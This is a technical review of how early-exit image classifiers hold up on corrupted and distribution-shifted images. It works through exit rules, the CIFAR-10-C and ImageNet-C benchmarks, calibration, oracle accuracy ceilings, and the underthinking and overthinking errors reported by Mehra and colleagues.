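# Robustness of early-exit neural networks to image corruption and distribution shift

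## Early-exit networks and the measurement of robustness

An early-exit neural network is an image classifier that can stop partway through its computation. An ordinary classifier runs every image through the same sequence of layers and outputs a label at the end, so a clear photograph of a horse takes as much computation to label as one taken from an odd angle in bad light. An early-exit network has extra classifiers at intermediate depths. When one of them gives a convincing enough answer, the network outputs that answer and skips the remaining layers. This is meant to save time and energy, which matters most on phones, cameras and other small devices.

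Engineers usually tune the test that decides when an early prediction is convincing enough to stop on images that resemble the training data. Images in everyday use often differ from that data because lenses fog over, cameras shake, or software compresses files too heavily. Robustness is how well a system keeps working under such changes. It has two parts for an early-exit network, because blur or noise can lower the network's accuracy and also change how much computation it saves.

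### How an image passes through the network

The layers of an image classifier form a chain. Each layer takes the features (arrays of numbers that describe the image) from the layer before it and transforms them. After the last layer, the final classifier computes one score $z_c$ for each class $c$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

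The classifier predicts the class with the highest of these probabilities, and that probability is its confidence. An intermediate classifier does the same with the features of an earlier layer. If its output passes the exit rule, the network stops there. Otherwise the features go on to the next layer, so no computation is repeated. The only extra computation is that of the intermediate classifier, which is usually small.

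Three designs became models for later early-exit networks. *BranchyNet* (Teerapittayanon, McDanel and Kung, 2017) added side branches to three standard networks and let an image exit at the first branch whose prediction was confident enough. *Multi-Scale Dense Networks for Resource Efficient Image Classification* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced MSDNet, which computes coarse, whole-image features from the first layer on so that even the earliest classifier can use them. *Shallow-Deep Networks* (Kaya, Hong and Dumitras, 2018) showed how to convert existing networks, including already trained ones, by attaching six small classifiers at about 15%, 30%, 45%, 60%, 75% and 90% of the network's total computation.

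The amount of computation that early exits can save depends on the images. Kaya and colleagues found that 95% of test images in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in 10 classes, did not need the full depth of the network. The figure was 81% for CIFAR-100, which has the same format but 100 classes, and 69% for Tiny ImageNet, which has 200. These figures assume a perfect exit rule. Teerapittayanon and colleagues used a real one and found that 94% of handwritten digits exited at the first branch of LeNet, a small network. In a much deeper ResNet, only 41% of CIFAR-10 images exited at the first branch, and 45% went through the whole network.

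### Training the classifiers together

Joint training fits all the classifiers, and the layers beneath them, at the same time. It minimises a weighted sum of their losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,\bigl[-\log p_k(y_n \mid x_n)\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the number of training images, $K$ is the number of classifiers including the final one, and $p_k(y_n \mid x_n)$ is the probability that classifier $k$ gives to the correct label $y_n$ of image $x_n$. The term in brackets is the cross-entropy loss of one classifier on one image. It is about 0.1 when the correct label has a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 when that probability is 0.1. The weight $w_k$ sets how much the loss of classifier $k$ counts.

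The loss weights matter because the classifiers share layers, and features that suit an early classifier may not suit a late one. Huang and colleagues inserted a single intermediate classifier into a ResNet and saw the final classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-100 fall by up to 7%. They argue that the early classifier pushes the first layers towards features that are immediately useful and discards information that later layers would have needed. MSDNet avoids most of this by connecting each layer directly to all the later ones. Kaya and colleagues, however, report that joint training often raised accuracy, by up to 4.5% on their harder tasks. The two results may not conflict, because Huang's test gave both losses equal weight, whereas Kaya's recipe starts each intermediate classifier at a weight of 0.01 and gradually increases it to the fraction of the full network's computation that the classifier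 uses, so the earliest classifiers never have much influence on training.

Joint training is the most common approach. *How to Train Your Multi-Exit Model?* (Kubaty, Wójcik and colleagues, 2025) compared it with disjoint training (train the main network, freeze it, then fit the intermediate classifiers) and mixed training (train the main network first, then train everything jointly). On ImageNet, with a small vision transformer and a quarter of the full computing budget, disjoint training reached 10% accuracy and joint training 36%. At the full budget, disjoint training reached 72% and joint training 68%. Mixed training came close to the better result in both cases. These results are all for clean images. The paper lists BranchyNet as disjoint, but the BranchyNet paper describes starting from the trained weights of the original network and then optimising all branches jointly, which is closer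 to mixed training.

### Exit rules

An exit rule tests each intermediate classifier in order of depth and stops the network at the first one that passes. Five rules account for most of the work on corrupted images. They differ in the test they apply and in what they do when no classifier passes.

| Exit rule | The network stops at exit $i$ when | If no exit qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | the highest class probability at exit $i$ exceeds a threshold $q$ | the most confident prediction from any exit becomes the output |
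| Entropy | the entropy of the probabilities at exit $i$ is below a threshold $T_i$ | the final classifier's prediction becomes the output |
| Patience | $t$ consecutive exits, ending with exit $i$, predict the same class | the final classifier's prediction becomes the output |
| Nearest neighbours | enough of the $k$ most similar training images get the same prediction at exit $i$ | the final classifier's prediction becomes the output |
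| Oracle | the prediction at exit $i$ is the true label | the final classifier's prediction becomes the output, and it is wrong |

The confidence rule in this form comes from Kaya and colleagues, who choose $q$ on a small held-out set to keep average computation within a set limit. Huang and colleagues use validation images to set a separate threshold for each exit, so that a planned share of images leaves there. Both methods base their thresholds on the network's confidence on clean images, so the planned shares are not guaranteed to hold on foggy ones.

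Entropy measures how evenly a classifier spreads its probabilities:

$$H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

The formula printed in the BranchyNet paper lacks the minus sign, but the rule only makes sense with it. The entropy rule uses all the class probabilities, while the confidence rule uses only the largest. For example, the three-class outputs (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) have the same confidence, but their entropies, with natural logarithms, are 0.67 and 0.95. An entropy threshold of 0.8 would therefore let the first image exit and send the second on to later layers.

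Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2020) proposed the patience rule for language models in *BERT Loses Patience* and also tried it on images. They argued that softmax probabilities tend to be overconfident, so a single classifier should not be able to end the computation alone. Patience values from different papers may be off by one because the papers count agreement differently. Zhou's counter starts at zero and goes up each time a prediction repeats the previous one, so a patience of 1 needs two agreeing classifiers. Mehra, Seto and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-Exit Models under Common Corruptions*, describe $t$ as the number of consecutive exits that agree, and the table uses this convention.

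Mehra and colleagues proposed the nearest-neighbour rule themselves. At each exit, the rule finds the training images whose features at that depth are closest to those of the new image (50 images for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100) and counts how many of them the exit's classifier assigns to the same class as the new image. The rule relies on this agreement instead of the classifier's probability, but it requires a search through stored features at every exit.

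The oracle cannot exist in practice because it needs the true label, but researchers use it as an upper bound. For one network on Tiny ImageNet, Kaya and colleagues found that at least one classifier was right on 75% of images, while the original network was right on 59%. Some of any such gap is due to luck. If seven classifiers guessed independently among ten classes, at least one would be right 52% of the time, and the oracle would count those cases as correct. Classifiers in one network are far from independent, so it is hard to say how much luck contributes, but an oracle figure always makes a network with many exits look better than it is.

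### A worked example

Suppose a network has three exits, at 30%, 60% and 100% of its total computation, and uses the confidence rule with a threshold of 0.8. Image A shows a cat and image B shows a dog. The table shows what each classifier would output if it ran.

| | Exit 1 (30%) | Exit 2 (60%) | Exit 3 (100%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image A (cat) | cat, 0.93 | cat, 0.96 | cat, 0.98 |
| Image B (dog) | cat, 0.55 | dog, 0.71 | dog, 0.88 |

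Image A meets the threshold at exit 1 and uses 30% of the full compute. Image B misses it at exit 1 (0.55) and exit 2 (0.71), so it stops at exit 3 and uses 100%. Average compute is therefore 65%. A patience rule that requires two agreeing exits would stop image A at exit 2 and image B at exit 3, for an average of 80%. The oracle would stop image A at exit 1 and image B at exit 2, for an average of 45%.

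If the threshold is lowered to 0.5, image B leaves at exit 1 as a cat, before reaching the first classifier that would have been correct. Mehra and colleagues call this mistake underthinking. If the threshold stays at 0.8 but exit 3 gives "cat, 0.68", no exit meets the threshold and the whole network runs. The confidence rule then falls back on its most confident prediction and outputs "dog" from exit 2. A rule that falls back on the final classifier instead outputs "cat", which is an example of overthinking, where the image passes a correct classifier and stops later at a wrong one.

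These percentages count arithmetic operations, and running time on a real machine may not change in proportion. According to *A Survey on Dynamic Neural Networks for Natural Language Processing* (2022), the main practical drawback is that the largest speed-up requires small batches, often of a single input. In a larger batch, the images that have finished must wait for the slowest one before the next batch can start.

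### Benchmarks of corrupted images

Measuring robustness takes damage that other people can reproduce. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, supplied it with ImageNet-C. They took the validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and applied 15 types of corruption at five severities each. None of the corruptions changes the label: a bus in fog is still a bus. The types fall into four families:

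- noise: Gaussian noise, shot noise and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C apply the same 15 corruption types at five severities to the 10,000 test images of each CIFAR set, which makes 75 corrupted copies of every image. The corruptions are simulated and the images measure only 32 by 32 pixels, so results on CIFAR-10-C may not hold for real images, such as those from a wet security camera. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the test corruptions because the benchmark is meant to measure how a network handles corruptions it was not trained on, and earlier work had found that a network tuned on one kind of blur does not necessarily handle another. The benchmark measures average performance rather than the worst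 case, which is tested with adversarial images that an attacker alters to defeat a particular classifier.

The standard summary is the mean corruption error. Let $E_{c,s}$ be the share of images that a network misclassifies under corruption $c$ at severity $s$. Some corruptions are simply harder than others, so the metric divides by the errors of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, on the same images:

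$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{c,s}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{c,s}}, \qquad \mathrm{mCE} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c} \mathrm{CE}_c$$

If a network gets 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60% of images wrong at the five levels of fog, and AlexNet gets 40%, 50%, 60%, 70% and 80% wrong, the network's corruption error for fog is 200/300, or 67%. Because the mean corruption error (mCE) is also relative to AlexNet, a ResNet-50's mCE of 76.7% means that it makes about three quarters as many errors as AlexNet on corrupted images, not that it mislabels 77% of them.

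A network can also have a low mCE because it is a better classifier overall. The relative mCE corrects for this by subtracting each network's error on clean images from its error on corrupted ones before dividing, so it measures only how much corruption increases the error. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that robustness by this measure barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet, even though accuracy improved a great deal.

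Papers on the CIFAR versions usually don't divide by a baseline model's error. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) reports plain error averaged over all corruptions and severities, which for ordinary training was 29% on CIFAR-10-C and 56% on CIFAR-100-C across four architectures. A 30% error on CIFAR-10-C is therefore not comparable to an mCE of 30% on ImageNet-C.

Neither version of the metric measures computation, which matters as much as accuracy for an early-exit network. A network could keep its accuracy on blurred images only by running nearly all of them through to the final exit. To account for this, Mehra and colleagues vary the exit threshold and plot accuracy against compute used, once for clean images and once for corrupted ones. They test a VGG-16 and a ResNet-56, both converted to shallow-deep networks, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

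### Calibration error

A confidence threshold is only as good as the confidence scores. A classifier is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its actual rate of correct answers: among all images to which it gives a confidence of 0.7, it should be right on 70%. The root-mean-square calibration error that Hendrycks and colleagues use measures the distance from this ideal:

$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{c}\Bigl[\bigl(P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = c) - c\bigr)^2\Bigr]}$$

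Suppose a classifier labels 200 images, 100 with a confidence of 0.9 and 100 with a confidence of 0.6. It gets 70 of the first hundred right and 60 of the second. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.2 and 0, the mean of their squares is 0.02, and the calibration error is the square root of that mean, about 0.14. Many papers instead report the expected calibration error, which averages the absolute gaps and would be 0.10 for this classifier.

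In this example, a threshold of 0.8 releases the first hundred images. Based on their confidence scores, 90 of the labels should be correct, but only 70 are. The overall calibration error does not show at which confidence levels such gaps occur, and only gaps above the threshold affect the released labels. Good calibration also does not imply accuracy. A classifier that gives every image a confidence of 0.5 and is right half the time has a calibration error of zero, but a threshold of 0.8 would release none of its images.

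### Three kinds of shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. The term covers at least three situations, and papers often treat them as one.

CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C contain corrupted images of known classes. The correct label is still among the network's possible outputs, so accuracy is a sensible measure, and a deeper layer may correctly classify an image that an early one got wrong.

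Known classes can also appear in a new style or setting, such as a dog in a pencil sketch, or a deer at night when all the training photographs were taken by day. The correct label is still one the network can choose, and the image may be perfectly sharp, but the class looks different. Learning to ignore noise does not teach a network anything about sketches, and the corruption benchmarks do not test for this kind of shift.

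Researchers often describe both corruption and changes of style as covariate shift, and the arrival of new classes as semantic shift. The phrase "out-of-distribution" is applied to all of them, though it is clearest when kept for unknown classes. No available label is correct for an image of an unknown class, and sending the image deeper into the network cannot change that. Accuracy is therefore meaningless for such images, and the useful measure is how reliably the system detects that it should not answer. None of the exit rules above has an output for "none of these". For example, the ten classes of CIFAR-10 are all animals and vehicles, so a network trained on them will give a photograph of a sunflower one of those ten labels, early if an intermediate classifier is confident and after the full computation if not.

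## How accurate intermediate classifiers are on corrupted images

An exit rule can only choose among the predictions that a network's classifiers make, so its accuracy cannot exceed the share of images that at least one classifier gets right. The most direct evidence comes from Mehra and colleagues, who measured this upper limit on corrupted images.

### Design of the experiment

Mehra and colleagues trained two convolutional networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-56, separately on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They added the six intermediate classifiers of a shallow-deep network to each, the first at about 15% of the full computation and the last at about 90%. Together with the final classifier, these produce seven predictions per image. Each intermediate classifier pools its features by mixing the maximum and average over neighbouring positions, then feeds the result into a single linear layer, so it depends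 almost entirely on the features extracted by the layers beneath it.

They trained all seven classifiers jointly and from scratch, for 100 passes through the training data. They augmented the training images with the standard random crops and horizontal flips but no noise or blur, so the 15 corruption types of CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C first appeared at test time. For comparison, they also trained ordinary versions of both networks without intermediate classifiers. The reported accuracies are averages over three runs.

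### Results with a perfect exit rule

The oracle exit rule selects a correct classifier whenever there is one, so its accuracy equals the ceiling. The table compares this accuracy with that of the ordinary ResNet-56. The gain and the share of errors removed follow from these two accuracies.

| Test images | Ordinary network | Oracle exit rule | Gain in points | Share of errors removed | Compute used by the oracle |
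|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (clean) | 91.2% | 96.3% | 5.1 | 58% | 26.0% |
| CIFAR-10-C | 66.7% | 80.1% | 13.4 | 40% | 43.8% |
| CIFAR-100 (clean) | 68.9% | 83.6% | 14.7 | 47% | 44.6% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 42.2% | 60.3% | 18.1 | 31% | 62.4% |

VGG-16 gives similar results on corrupted images. Its accuracy with the oracle is 80.3% on CIFAR-10-C and 61.5% on CIFAR-100-C, compared with 70.4% and 46.4% without it. Accuracy varied by less than a point between runs, so chance differences in training cannot explain these gaps.

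Mehra and colleagues take these results as a sign that early exits could reduce a network's computation and improve its accuracy on corrupted images without special training. But the realistic exit rules they tried were only about one point more accurate than the last layer.

The oracle's gain is larger on clean CIFAR-100 (14.7 points) than on CIFAR-10-C (13.4 points), so a large gain does not require corruption. A final classifier that is often wrong is enough, because it leaves many errors for the other six to correct. The final classifier makes many more errors on corrupted images, but the oracle can correct a smaller fraction of them. That fraction falls from 58% to 40% on the CIFAR-10 images, from 47% to 31% on the CIFAR-100 images, and from 48% to 34% for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10.

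The comparison is somewhat uncertain because the baseline, an ordinary network, is a separate model rather than the last exit of the early-exit network. It therefore mixes the effect of having several exits with the effect of joint training. Results from Kaya and colleagues and from Kubaty and colleagues show that joint training alone can raise or lower the final classifier's accuracy by several points.

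### The compute figures

Mehra and colleagues label their compute column as a reduction in the compute required, but its values only make sense as compute used. The ordinary network is listed at 100%, yet it runs all its layers and so saves nothing. If the values were savings, the oracle would also save more on corrupted images than on clean ones (43.8% against 26.0% for CIFAR-10), even though fewer corrupted images have a correct classifier where it can stop.

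If the reported values are compute used, ResNet-56 saves 56% on CIFAR-10-C and 38% on CIFAR-100-C, and VGG-16 saves 61% and 43%. The mean of these four savings is 49%, well above the 40% average stated in the paper's text. The 40% figure may come from reading the two CIFAR-10-C entries, 39.4% and 43.8%, as savings, as they are labelled.

These values also show roughly where in the network correct predictions first appear. The oracle uses 100% of the full network's compute on an image that no classifier gets right. On CIFAR-10-C, 19.9% of images are in this group for ResNet-56, so they account for 19.9 of the 43.8 points of compute. The other 80.1% account for the remaining 23.9 points, an average of about 30% of the full network per image. The same calculation for clean CIFAR-10 gives 23%.

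Most of the oracle's extra compute on corrupted images therefore goes to images that no classifier labels correctly. When at least one classifier labels a corrupted image correctly, the first to do so is usually an early one. The 30% figure makes the network look slightly better than it is, because the average excludes the hardest corrupted images and because early classifiers get some images right by chance.

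### How much of the oracle's gain is luck

With seven independent random guessers, the oracle would score 52% on ten classes but only 7% ($1 - 0.99^7$) on 100 classes.

Mehra and colleagues do make one comparison with chance. For each CIFAR-10 image, they count how many of ResNet-56's exits are correct, and they compare the resulting histogram with that of a random network with the same number of exits. The counts for the random network follow a binomial distribution:

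$$P(m \text{ exits correct}) = \binom{7}{m}\, p^m (1-p)^{7-m}$$

Here $p$ is the chance that a single exit is correct. If every exit guessed at random among the ten classes, $p$ would be 0.1, and 48% of images would have no correct exit, 37% would have one, 12% would have two, and fewer than 3% would have more. The trained network has several correct exits on a large share of the images, so its exits are not all guessing at random. Random guessing was already unlikely, because the ordinary version of the network classifies two thirds of the corrupted images correctly.

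A harder test uses only the images that the final classifier gets wrong, since the oracle cannot gain anything on the others. The ordinary ResNet-56 is wrong on 33.3% of CIFAR-10-C. Suppose that the early-exit network's final classifier has the same error rate, and that the six intermediate classifiers guess at random on the images it gets wrong. At least one of them would be right on $1 - 0.9^6$, or 47%, of those images, which would add 15.6 points to the accuracy. The measured gain on CIFAR-10-C is 13.4 points, so its size alone is not evidence that the intermediate classifiers have useful information that the final one lacks.

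On CIFAR-100-C, however, the same calculation predicts a gain of 3.4 points and the measured gain is 18.1, so blind guessing cannot explain it. Luck could still contribute, because a classifier that has narrowed an image down to an oak or a maple is choosing between two classes rather than 100. If the image shows one of those trees and two exits happen to choose differently between them, one exit is right and the oracle counts the image as correct.

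Real exits also tend to repeat each other's mistakes. If seven independent classifiers were each right on half of the images, all seven would be wrong on fewer than 1%. In ResNet-56, all seven exits are wrong on 20% of CIFAR-10-C images. Exits that usually agree give an image fewer different labels, which makes it less likely that one of them is right by chance. The 52% therefore probably overstates the role of luck.

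A fairer baseline would also give credit for the final classifier's second and third choices. If the seven exits produce two different labels for a typical image, the oracle should have to beat the final classifier's top-two accuracy, which counts an image as correct when either of the two most probable classes is correct. Mehra and colleagues do not report this comparison.

They give one relevant figure, writing that 5% more of the images are correct twice in the network than only at the last exit. The wording is ambiguous, but it probably means that the share of images classified correctly by at least two exits is 5 percentage points higher than the last exit's accuracy. If so, requiring a second correct prediction removes more than half of the oracle's gain on CIFAR-10-C.

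### Accuracy at a single exit

The oracle pools seven classifiers, so its score is a poor guide to how accurate any one of them is. Mehra and colleagues provide some visual evidence about individual exits by projecting ResNet-56's features at exits 1, 3, 5 and 7 onto a plane, using CIFAR-10 images with medium-severity Gaussian noise. At the earlier exits, noisy images of different classes lie close together instead of forming separate clusters. Such projections can distort distances, but the plots suggest that the early classifiers have little information for telling classes apart when an image is noisy.

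An exit can be inaccurate on corrupted images because the features have lost the information needed to identify the class, or because the information is there in a form that a classifier fitted to clean images cannot use. *Early-exit deep neural networks for distorted images* (2021) kept the main network the same and trained separate sets of intermediate classifiers for different distortions. The set trained on blurred images was more accurate than the set trained on clean images at every level of blur above zero, which suggests that the second cause explains at least part of the loss.

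Intermediate classifiers alone do not seem to protect a network against image corruption. Pacheco, Oliveira and Couto (2024) found in *Early Exit Deep Neural Networks for Distorted Images on Edge Environments* that early-exit networks were as sensitive to blur as conventional ones.

### Intermediate features in ordinary networks

Another reason to expect good accuracy from intermediate classifiers is that earlier layers are less specialised to the training data than the last layers, so their features might survive a distribution shift better. Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, tested this on ordinary networks. They used publicly available networks where these existed and trained a few themselves. They froze the layers and fitted a linear classifier, known as a probe, to the features of each one. They then compared the best probe on an intermediate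 layer with a probe on the last features before the network's own classifier.

They ran the comparison with probes fitted to labelled images from the shifted data (the few-shot setting) and with probes fitted to the original training data (the zero-shot setting). The second setting is not strictly zero-shot, because they still used labelled images from the shifted data to choose the layer. For the corrupted CIFAR images, they chose the layer using half of the test images and measured accuracy on the other half.

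Only the CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C tests involve corruption, and they use only the highest severity. In the zero-shot setting, the best intermediate layer was 2 to 5 points more accurate than the last one on CIFAR-10-C, averaged over corruption types. This held for every architecture tested, including ResNets, DenseNets and a vision transformer, which was the most accurate at 71%. On CIFAR-100-C the gain was 3 points for a ResNet-18 and 1 point for a vision transformer.

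The largest gains came from a different kind of shift, in which groups that are rare in the training data count for more at test time. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, one such group is blond men. Accuracy on the worst-classified group rose from 56% to 82% with an intermediate layer instead of the last one. Gains on images in an unfamiliar style were small: 2 points for silhouettes and for images whose shape and texture suggest different classes, 0.9 points for ImageNet-A and 0.3 for ImageNet-R, two sets of unusual images of ImageNet classes. For these ImageNet variants, the layer was chosen using the test images themselves, which biases the results upwards and could account for the gains on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R.

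Uselis and Oh fitted linear probes to corrupted images in a few-shot setting. The table shows how the probes' accuracy on corrupted images changes with depth.

| Features | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10-C | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100-C | Vision transformer, CIFAR-10-C | Vision transformer, CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three layers before the last | 74.6% | 30.4% | 73.5% | 42.0% |
| Two layers before the last | 75.7% | 42.7% | 75.2% | 41.8% |
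| One layer before the last | 70.8% | 45.0% | 76.0% | 47.5% |
| Last | 70.3% | 44.0% | 74.7% | 47.7% |

On CIFAR-10-C, ResNet-18's features from two layers before the last are clearly better than those from the last layer. On CIFAR-100-C, the advantage is only one point, and features from three layers before the last are far worse. The vision transformer's last features are within about a point of its best ones on both datasets. Whether earlier features are better therefore depends on the task and the architecture, and where they are, they come from the later part of the network. ResNet-18 has eight layers as counted in the paper, so its best layer for CIFAR-10-C is the sixth. These results don't support high accuracy at an exit 15% of the way through the network.

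Earlier layers of a ResNet also give a probe more features per image. The sixth layer of the ResNet-18 has 4,096 features and the eighth has 512. To check whether this explained the result, Uselis and Oh compressed every layer's features to 512 numbers and refitted the probes. The sixth layer's probe was still more accurate on CIFAR-10-C, at 74.6% compared with 69.9% for the eighth layer's.

### Why earlier features might be more stable

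Uselis and Oh suggest that a distribution shift moves intermediate features less than it moves the last ones. They measure this by comparing distances between images in the feature space of layer $l$:

$$s_l = \left|\,1 - \frac{d_l(\text{training}, \text{test})}{d_l(\text{training}, \text{training})}\,\right|$$

The score is the average squared distance between a training image and a shifted test image, divided by the average squared distance between two training images, minus one. If these averages are 13 and 10, the score is 0.3. A score of zero means that the shifted images are, on average, no further from the training images than the training images are from each other.

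Intermediate layers of a ResNet-18 scored lower than the last layer on both corrupted CIFAR sets. A second measure compares the distribution of each feature's values on clean and corrupted images. Layers with larger changes on this measure also tended to have less accurate probes.

This fits their explanation but doesn't establish it, because the comparison covers only a handful of layers, which differ in many other ways. A layer can also be stable under corruption but useless for classification, as it would be if it gave the same output for every image.

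A related explanation is that the last layers discard detail that might help to identify a corrupted image. Late in training, a network tends to pull all the images of a class towards a single point in feature space, an effect known as neural collapse. This suits the training images but removes that detail. Uselis and Oh found the strongest collapse in the last features of their ResNet-18s, on both clean and corrupted images.

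### From frozen networks to early exits

These findings do not carry over directly to early-exit networks. The networks that Uselis and Oh studied were trained with a classifier only at the end, so nothing pushed their middle layers to separate the classes. Joint training pushes the middle layers to do this. If specialisation makes the last features fragile, an intermediate classifier might make the layers just beneath it fragile in the same way. Testing this conjecture would require running the same probes on a jointly trained network.

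The procedure also differs from early exiting because Uselis and Oh select one layer for a whole dataset, whereas an exit rule decides image by image, without labels. They treat each corruption type as a separate dataset, so they may use different layers for fog and noise. The best layer for a given corruption often differed between CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C. To find the right layer for a working camera, an engineer would need labelled examples of the bad conditions.

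On clean images, accuracy generally rose with depth and was highest at or near the last layer, so a network that always used the layer best suited to corrupted images would usually lose some accuracy on clean ones.

### Larger images and vision transformers

All the exact corruption figures above come from 32-by-32-pixel images. A limited search in October 2026 found no published tests of early-exit networks on ImageNet-C, or of vision transformers with exits on any corruption benchmark. The vision transformers in Uselis and Oh's study were trained without exits. Kubaty and colleagues trained a vision transformer with exits on ImageNet, but they compared training methods on clean images.

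More recent work on degraded images has continued to use small networks. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) includes an experiment with exits on a MobileNet, a compact network for phones and similar devices. The experiment uses CIFAR-10 and Caltech-256, a collection of photographs of everyday objects, with Gaussian blur as the only corruption. It is unknown whether the oracle's gain would be as large for a transformer on full-size photographs.

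## Why exit rules stop too early or too late on corrupted images

Mehra and colleagues tested realistic exit rules based on confidence, patience and nearest neighbours on corrupted images. These rules were only about one percentage point more accurate than the final classifier, a small fraction of the oracle's gain.

### Accuracy of the realistic rules

Each rule has a setting that makes it stricter or more lenient, and Mehra and colleagues tried five values of each.

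| Rule | Settings tested | What the strictest setting requires |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 | No probability can exceed 1.0, so the whole network runs and the most confident of the seven predictions becomes the output |
| Patience | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Five exits in a row must agree |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 0.99 | All 50 neighbours (CIFAR-10) or 199 of 200 (CIFAR-100) must get the same prediction as the image |

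A patience of 1, taken literally, would stop every image at the first exit, so the experiment may have used Zhou's count, which requires one more agreeing exit at each patience value.

Mehra and colleagues plot accuracy against compute and don't give a separate figure for each rule. They report that the gap between the realistic rules and the oracle is on average 5 points wider on corrupted images than on clean ones, and more than 5 points wider on CIFAR-100. Stricter settings use more compute but do not narrow the gap.

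The gain over the final classifier can also be small on clean images. In tests by Kaya and colleagues, a jointly trained ResNet-56 with the confidence rule was at most 0.2 points more accurate than the ordinary network on CIFAR-10 and 2.1 points more accurate on CIFAR-100.

The ordinary ResNet-56 always runs to the end, yet its gap to the oracle also grows on corrupted images, by 8.3 points for CIFAR-10 and 3.4 for CIFAR-100. The realistic exit rules do about as badly on corrupted images as never stopping early, which is disappointing but does not make them unusually fragile.

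### Underthinking and overthinking

To find out where the rules go wrong, Mehra and colleagues sort their errors into two sets. Let $A$ be the set of all test images, and let $O$ be the images that at least one exit classifies correctly. For an image $x$ with true label $y$, let $\ell^*(x)$ be the first correct exit, $\ell(x)$ the exit whose prediction the rule outputs, and $f^i(x)$ the prediction at exit $i$. Then:

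$$\mathrm{UT} = \{x \in O : \ell(x) < \ell^*(x)\}$$

$$\mathrm{OT} = \{x \in O : \ell(x) > \ell^*(x) \ \text{ and } \ f^{\ell(x)}(x) \neq y\}$$

UT (underthinking) is the set of images for which the rule chooses an exit before the first correct one. OT (overthinking) is the set for which it passes a correct exit and chooses a later one that is wrong. Kaya and colleagues used "overthinking" more broadly, to include images that the network classifies correctly at both an early exit and the final one, because the extra layers waste computation. OT excludes these images because it contains only errors.

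The confidence rule can cause underthinking even when it saves no computation. If no exit reaches the threshold, all seven classifiers run. If the rule then falls back on a wrong prediction from exit 1 although exit 4 was right, the image still belongs to UT. Underthinking therefore depends on which prediction the rule chose, though it usually also means that computation stopped too early.

### How the two sets account for the gap

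These definitions imply an equation that Mehra and colleagues do not write down. The oracle classifies every image in $O$ correctly and every other image incorrectly. A realistic rule also gets every image outside $O$ wrong, because no exit has the right answer, so the two can only differ on images in $O$. There are three possibilities for such an image:

- The rule chooses an exit before $\ell^*(x)$. The prediction must be wrong, since $\ell^*(x)$ is the first correct exit, and the image is in UT.
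- The rule chooses $\ell^*(x)$ itself, and the prediction is correct.
- The rule chooses a later exit. The prediction is either correct or wrong, and if it is wrong, the image is in OT.

No image can be in both sets, because the chosen exit cannot be both before and after the first correct one. The accuracy lost to the oracle is therefore exactly the share of images in the two sets:

$$\text{accuracy}_{\text{oracle}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{rule}} = \frac{|\mathrm{UT}| + |\mathrm{OT}|}{|A|}$$

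Mehra and colleagues plot the sizes of UT and OT as percentages of $O$, so these percentages must be multiplied by the oracle's accuracy before they can be used in this equation. Suppose a rule scores 67.7% on CIFAR-10-C, one percentage point more than the ordinary ResNet-56. It trails the oracle's 80.1% by 12.4 points, so UT and OT together make up 12.4/80.1, or about 15.5%, of $O$.

The example below has four images and three exits, and it uses the confidence rule with a threshold of 0.8.

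| Image | Exit 1 | Exit 2 | Exit 3 | Output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ship) | plane, 0.85 | ship, 0.75 | ship, 0.90 | plane, from exit 1 | Underthinking |
| 2 (cat) | cat, 0.52 | dog, 0.65 | dog, 0.89 | dog, from exit 3 | Overthinking |
| 3 (frog) | frog, 0.60 | frog, 0.84 | bird, 0.90 | frog, from exit 2 | Correct, but one exit late |
| 4 (deer) | horse, 0.55 | horse, 0.70 | horse, 0.92 | horse, from exit 3 | No exit is correct |

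The oracle classifies images 1, 2 and 3 correctly, so its accuracy is 75%. The confidence rule classifies only image 3 correctly, so its accuracy is 25%. The 50-point gap comes from one underthought image and one overthought image, at 25 points each. Both the oracle and the rule get image 4 wrong, so it does not affect the gap.

The oracle counts exits that are correct only by chance, so some images are classed as UT or OT even though no sensible rule could have picked those exits.

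### Why a higher threshold does not close the gap

Raising the threshold can stop some images from exiting too early but make others exit too late. In the example, a threshold of 0.88 keeps image 1 in the network until exit 3, which correctly labels it a ship. But image 3, with a confidence of 0.84 at exit 2, now also continues to exit 3, which mislabels the frog as a bird. Underthinking falls from one image to none, overthinking rises from one to two, and accuracy remains at 25%, even though all four images now run through the whole network.

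Mehra and colleagues also found that stricter settings on their networks reduced underthinking but increased overthinking, leaving the gap to the oracle about the same. A stricter setting generally sends images to later exits, which can correct earlier mistakes but also gives correct predictions more chances to become wrong.

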